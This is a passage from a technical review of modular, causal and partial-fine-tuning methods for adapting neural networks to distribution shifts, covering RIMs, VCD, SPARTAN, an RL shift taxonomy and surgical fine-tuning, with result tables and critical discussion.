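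The competition restricts changes to the modules' states but not to their weights. During training, gradients still pass through a module at steps where it was inactive. The design therefore separates the modules' computations but does not by itself confine relearning to one module.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether RIMs generalise to new conditions without further training. In one task, the network reads a short sequence of characters, receives a run of blank inputs, then must reproduce the sequence. The number of blanks rose from 50 in training to 200 in testing. In another task, the network reads an image of a handwritten digit pixel by pixel and classifies it. The test images were larger than the training images, which were 14 pixels wide. The table gives the copying error (cross-entropy, where 0 is perfect) and the percentage accuracy on digits. The relational memory core is a network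 whose memory slots all interact at every step.

| Model | Copying error, 200 blanks | Digits, 16 × 16 | Digits, 19 × 19 | Digits, 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 0.00 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | – | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, all 6 active | – | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 3.56 | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational memory core | 0.13 | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
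| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

All the models copied perfectly after 50 blanks, so the differences in the first column come from the shift. The results for digits are less consistent. With four active modules, RIMs did far better than the LSTM on 19 × 19 images, but with five they did worse. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so some of this variation may be noise.

After training on videos of four bouncing balls, RIMs also predicted videos of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and they outperformed it at many Atari games. Without competition for the input, RIMs did substantially worse on Atari but still better than the LSTM, so competition can't explain the whole gain.

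### Modules that learn faster than their connections

*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) changed how the weights are trained. A fast loop updates the weights of the active modules over short stretches of experience, and a slow loop updates only the two attention mechanisms, over stretches four times as long. This assumes that individual pieces of knowledge need revising more often than the way they fit together. Bengio and colleagues' method for learning causal direction similarly separates mechanisms from beliefs about the graph.

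In the main zero-shot test, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. It trained in small rooms and was then tested in larger ones:

| Model | Success in larger rooms | Success in the largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| RIMs, two learning speeds | 100% | 47% |
| LSTM | 100% | 19% |
| RIMs, one learning speed | 89% | 2% |

Dividing the network into modules did not help on its own, since the original RIMs did worse than the LSTM. The improvement came from learning at two speeds, which may not require modules. An LSTM with fast and slow weights also learned better than an ordinary one, but the transfer test did not include it. Madan and colleagues found that it matters which parts learn quickly. Performance was poor when attention learned quickly and the modules slowly, and just lowering the learning rate for attention slowed training.

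This only partly tests the sparse-change assumption, because keys and doors work the same way in a large room, so no obvious mechanism has changed. The fast loop also selects modules by relevance to the current input, but a module that represents doors should change when locks start working differently, not whenever a door comes into view.

### Collapse and specialisation

It is hard to tell whether a module has learned a real mechanism if nobody has listed the mechanisms. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore built artificial tasks with known rules. Each example includes a label $c$ that states which of $R$ equally common rules applies. In the simplest tasks, the input is a pair of numbers and the answer is

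$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

One rule might add the two numbers and another subtract them. In a second family of tasks, the network has to find the best matches for each item in a list, and the rule determines what counts as a match and how to combine the results. In a third, the rule determines how a hidden state changes at each step of a sequence. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32.

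Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of model. The modular ones had as many modules as there were rules, and their output was a weighted sum of the modules' answers, $\hat y = \sum_m p_m \hat y_m$. They differed in where the weights $p_m$ came from:

| Model | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | None, since it is a single network |
| Modular | Each module's confidence, computed from the inputs and the rule label |
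| Modular, label only | A learned function of the rule label |
| Oracle | The true rule, with one module reserved for each |

They then measured two ways in which a modular network can go wrong. *Collapse* means that some modules do little or no work. If $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the work, one measure of collapse is

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m),$$

which is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if at least one is never used. A second measure takes the underuse of every module into account. *Specialisation* means that different modules handle different rules. One measure of how far a network falls short of it is

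$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m; r)$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, which is high if the rule determines which module responds. With four rules, these formulas give:

| Routing | $C$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Modules chosen at random | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules share a module, and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

A network can therefore use all its modules equally without specialising at all. Mittal and colleagues used two further measures of specialisation. One is the distance between the network's routing and the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. The other tests whether the modules' shares of the work follow changes in how often each rule occurs.

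They trained about 20,000 models and tested them on data from the training distribution and out of distribution, with more widely spread inputs or sequences of different lengths. The oracle performed best in most comparisons. Perfect specialisation improved performance on both kinds of test, especially when there were many rules, and made training faster. With few rules, monolithic networks performed about as well, and sometimes better.

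Networks that had to learn the routing did not find this solution. They usually beat monolithic networks, but often by a small margin. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, when specialisation would have helped most. Routing by the label alone helped only slightly. These networks could represent everything the oracle could, so the problem was in the training.

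Two features of the study limit this conclusion. The models received new examples at every training step, so the study didn't test scarce data, where an inductive bias should help most. Mittal and colleagues also used generic settings without tuning them. They suggest extra training terms that might help, such as load balancing, which encourages a network to use its modules equally. Load balancing directly addresses collapse, but random routing also uses modules equally, so equal use doesn't guarantee specialisation.

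Modular networks can outperform monolithic ones while specialising badly, so when RIMs beat an LSTM, we can't assume that their modules had come to match separate mechanisms. A simpler explanation for their success on the copying task is that inactive modules keep their states unchanged, so they can store the characters through 200 blanks as easily as through 50. This would help whether or not the modules corresponded to anything in the world. Goyal and colleagues did show that different modules were active during the blanks, which is some evidence of specialisation, though in a task with only two or three phases.

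Mittal and colleagues also did not test what happens when one rule changes. Their out-of-distribution tests changed the inputs but kept every rule the same. The oracle would presumably do well in that case, since it could retrain one module and keep the rest.

### World models that find the changed mechanism

Some systems search explicitly for the mechanism that changed. They are world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will develop, including in response to its own actions. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, describe one such model, VCD. An encoder turns each observation into a list of hidden variables $z_i$, and a separate small network predicts each variable's next value from its direct causes. In training environment $k$, the prediction is

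$$p^{k}(z^t \mid z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}) = \prod_i p_i^{(0)}(z_i^t \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)^{\,1-R_{ki}}\; p_i^{(k)}(z_i^t \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)^{\,R_{ki}},$$

where $a$ is the action and $\mathrm{PA}_i$ contains the direct causes of $z_i$ at the previous step. The switch $R_{ki}$ is 0 if the environment uses the shared mechanism $p_i^{(0)}$ and 1 if it needs its own version, $p_i^{(k)}$. Training learns the encoder, the causal graph and the switches together, with a penalty for every arrow and every switch that is on. In a new environment, VCD keeps the shared mechanisms and learns only the new switches and the mechanisms they select.

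Lei and colleagues tested VCD on a simulation of four particles that attract or repel one another. They trained it in an undisturbed environment and five altered ones, then moved it to a new environment in which one particle could move only horizontally. One baseline used a single prediction network for all environments, and another trained a new network for each. With few examples from the new environment, both baselines overfitted and VCD was much more accurate. When the observations were linear mixtures of the particles' positions, VCD needed only one trajectory to identify the one variable whose mechanism had changed. Three other alterations gave similar results.

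The training environments were harder to interpret. With the linear mixtures, VCD found all the changed variables but also flagged five that hadn't changed. It turned on 18 of the 80 possible switches with the linear mixtures and 31 with images, so the learned changes were less sparse when the observations were more complex.

The number of changed mechanisms again depends on the choice of variables. VCD's true variables were the horizontal and vertical positions of the four particles, eight in all. Removing one spring changes the mechanisms of four of these variables, because the spring pulls on two particles in two directions. Of the 18 alterations that Lei and colleagues list, eight affect half the variables in this way. If the spring's stiffness were a separate variable, removing the spring would change only one mechanism.

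A fixed causal graph has another weakness. Any two balls on a billiard table might collide, so the graph has to connect every ball to every other, although most of them have no influence on one another at any given moment. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) replaces the fixed graph with one that depends on the current state. It uses a transformer with a learned on-off mask that controls which objects each object can receive information from. Training minimises the expected number of connections while keeping predictions as accurate as those of a fully connected model.

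SPARTAN represents each training environment by a learned vector, called a token. A connection from the token to an object means that the environment alters that object's behaviour. To adapt to a new environment, SPARTAN keeps its weights fixed and fits only a new token to the new data, so by design it has little to relearn.

The tests included a version of the video game Pong and a physics simulator with ladders, cannons and balls. Some new environments combined changes from training, such as one to the ball and another to a paddle, and others had a different number of objects. After five trajectories, SPARTAN had a lower error than a fine-tuned transformer in every comparison. In environments used in training, it often did as well as if it had been given the environment's identity. Its sparse connections did not worsen ordinary predictions, and on real traffic data its error was 0.52, compared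 with 0.51 for a standard transformer.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from sparse connections. The transformer adapted by fine-tuning its weights and SPARTAN by fitting a token, which could reduce overfitting even in a densely connected model. A zero-shot test that removed objects with no influence on the prediction gives clearer evidence for sparse connections. On the traffic data, removing irrelevant vehicles changed the standard transformer's error by 33 per cent. An earlier method that trained on modified traffic scenes reduced the change to 22 per cent, and SPARTAN's was smaller still.

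Both systems had favourable conditions. The researchers designed the alterations, and VCD assumes that the process that turns the variables into observations never changes. SPARTAN received its objects already separated, so it did not have to learn disentangled representations. Lei and colleagues also note that if a ball started teleporting, no token might describe that behaviour, whereas a fine-tuned network could eventually learn it.

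### Which part of the system changes

An agent's surroundings are only one part of the system that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's experience into a state $s$, an observation $o$, an action $a$, the next state $s'$ and a reward $r$:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

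A shift changes at least one of five components: the starting state, the observations, how the agent's software or hardware carries out its policy, the transitions between states, and the rewards. Changes to the policy that come from learning don't count as a shift.

Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in a simulated grid, where agents had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The change came after 250 episodes, and the agents went on learning for another 150. Their average success rates for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, imply the following losses over those 150 episodes, compared with no change:

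| Component | What changed | Loss in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The agent's view moved by one cell in each direction | 55 points |
| Starting state | The agent started on the right instead of at the bottom | 44 points |
| Rewards | Hitting obstacles cost less and moving cost more | 25 points |
| Transitions | The obstacles began to move | 19 points |
| Policy implementation | The agent's scores for each action were rounded | 13 points |

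In this description, all five changes are equally sparse, but their effects differ greatly. Their ranking by harm also depends on the algorithm. DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, but that change harmed PPO, another standard algorithm, the most. PPO lost little when its view moved. The changes aren't matched in size by any common measure, so the table doesn't show that one component matters more in general.

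Published benchmarks also show that performance depends on which component changes. In a set of manipulation tasks, the method PIE-G had a success rate of about 86 per cent in training, 60 per cent after large changes to the colours in the scene and 16 per cent after large changes to the camera. For another method, SGQN, the figures were 89, 32 and 51 per cent. Which method appears to generalise better therefore depends on whether the test changes the colours or the camera.

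VCD looks for changes only in the transitions, so if the camera moved, it would have to model the new view as a change in how objects behave. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the changed component from an agent's data to future work.

### Updating part of an ordinary network

An ordinary network also has parts, its layers, even though nobody designed them to match causal mechanisms. The usual way to adapt a pretrained image classifier is to fine-tune either all the layers or the last few. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tried updating one block of layers at a time and keeping the rest fixed. The best block depended on the kind of shift:

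| Shift | Best block | Accuracy, best block only | Accuracy, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, such as noisy ones (CIFAR-C) | First | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes of familiar classes, such as different vegetables (Entity-30) | Middle | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Every class label replaced by another (CIFAR-Flip) | Last | 93.8% | 85.9% |

Natural shifts followed a similar pattern. On medical images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, updating only the first layer of a CLIP model gave 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.3 per cent for updating the whole network and 87.5 per cent for updating the last three layers. On satellite images from different regions and years, updating the last three layers worked best.

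A two-layer network shows why the location matters. Suppose it computes $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, where $B$ and $v$ are the weights of the first and last layers and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. If a new camera turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, and $A$ is invertible, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ restores the original outputs exactly. Changing $v$ may not be enough, because the first layer may already have discarded necessary information. If the inputs stay the same but every target doubles, doubling $v$ is enough. Lee and colleagues also constructed a case with few new examples in which updating the first layer alone reaches zero error but updating both layers never does. When both are updated, the last layer changes to fit the new examples, and the network loses part of what it had learned before.

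The advantage is greatest when new data are scarce, as it was for the causal models in earlier experiments. On corrupted images, it appeared with one example per class and shrank as the number of examples grew.

The learner also has to find the right block. When Lee and colleagues tried every block and picked one using held-out labelled examples, average accuracy across seven tasks was 2.8 points higher than with full fine-tuning. An automatic method, which makes larger updates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights, gained only 0.8 points on average.

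Lee and colleagues connect their results to the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A corruption changes how a scene becomes an image but not what the scene contains, so adapting the network should require changing only the part that undoes this process. Their experiments support the view that it matters which weights are updated, as well as how many. If freezing most of the network helped only by reducing overfitting, we might expect the same small block to work best for every shift, but the best block differed between shifts.

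However, a layer is a stage of processing rather than a causal mechanism. The first block does the early processing of the whole image, so it would have to change whether one mechanism or ten had altered the pixels. A second experiment shows that updating one part of a network can make up for a fault in another. Lee and colleagues damaged one block of a network by adding noise to its weights, then retrained one block at a time. When the damage was in the last layer, retraining the block before it gave 92.0 per cent accuracy and retraining the last layer itself gave 91.8 per cent. Researchers had also constructed most of the shifts to change one aspect of the data. The results support the idea that a network can often adapt to a local change with a local update, but they are more an analogy to the sparse-change assumption than a test of it, because they don't show that natural shifts start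 at a few high-level variables.

### Large pretrained models

In large language models, training changes more than a small part of the network. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, after further training on worked examples or by reinforcement learning. About 98 per cent of the parameters had changed in every version. This count includes parameters that changed only slightly, so a few large changes could still account for most of the difference in behaviour. Further training also teaches many things at once, so a network might need to change widely even if it had a separate module for each.

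How much each part of a network changes isn't a reliable guide to which parts needed to change either. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the late layers of language models change most during fine-tuning, while the early layers act almost as if frozen. It attributes this partly to gradients weakening as they pass back through the network, which would make the late layers change most even if a new task required a change near the input.

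*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) comes closer to the experiments of Lee and colleagues. It studies models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions, and examines whether the resources needed for adaptation depend on the region of the network and the kind of shift. Its method adds small trainable components to some regions, with a size chosen for each, and leaves other regions frozen. Four test conditions each change one thing: the colours and noise in the image, the clutter in the workspace, the object to be handled, or the wording of the instruction. A fifth changes all four, so sparse and dense shifts can be compared directly in a large model. These shifts affect only what the robot receives, not how its surroundings behave.
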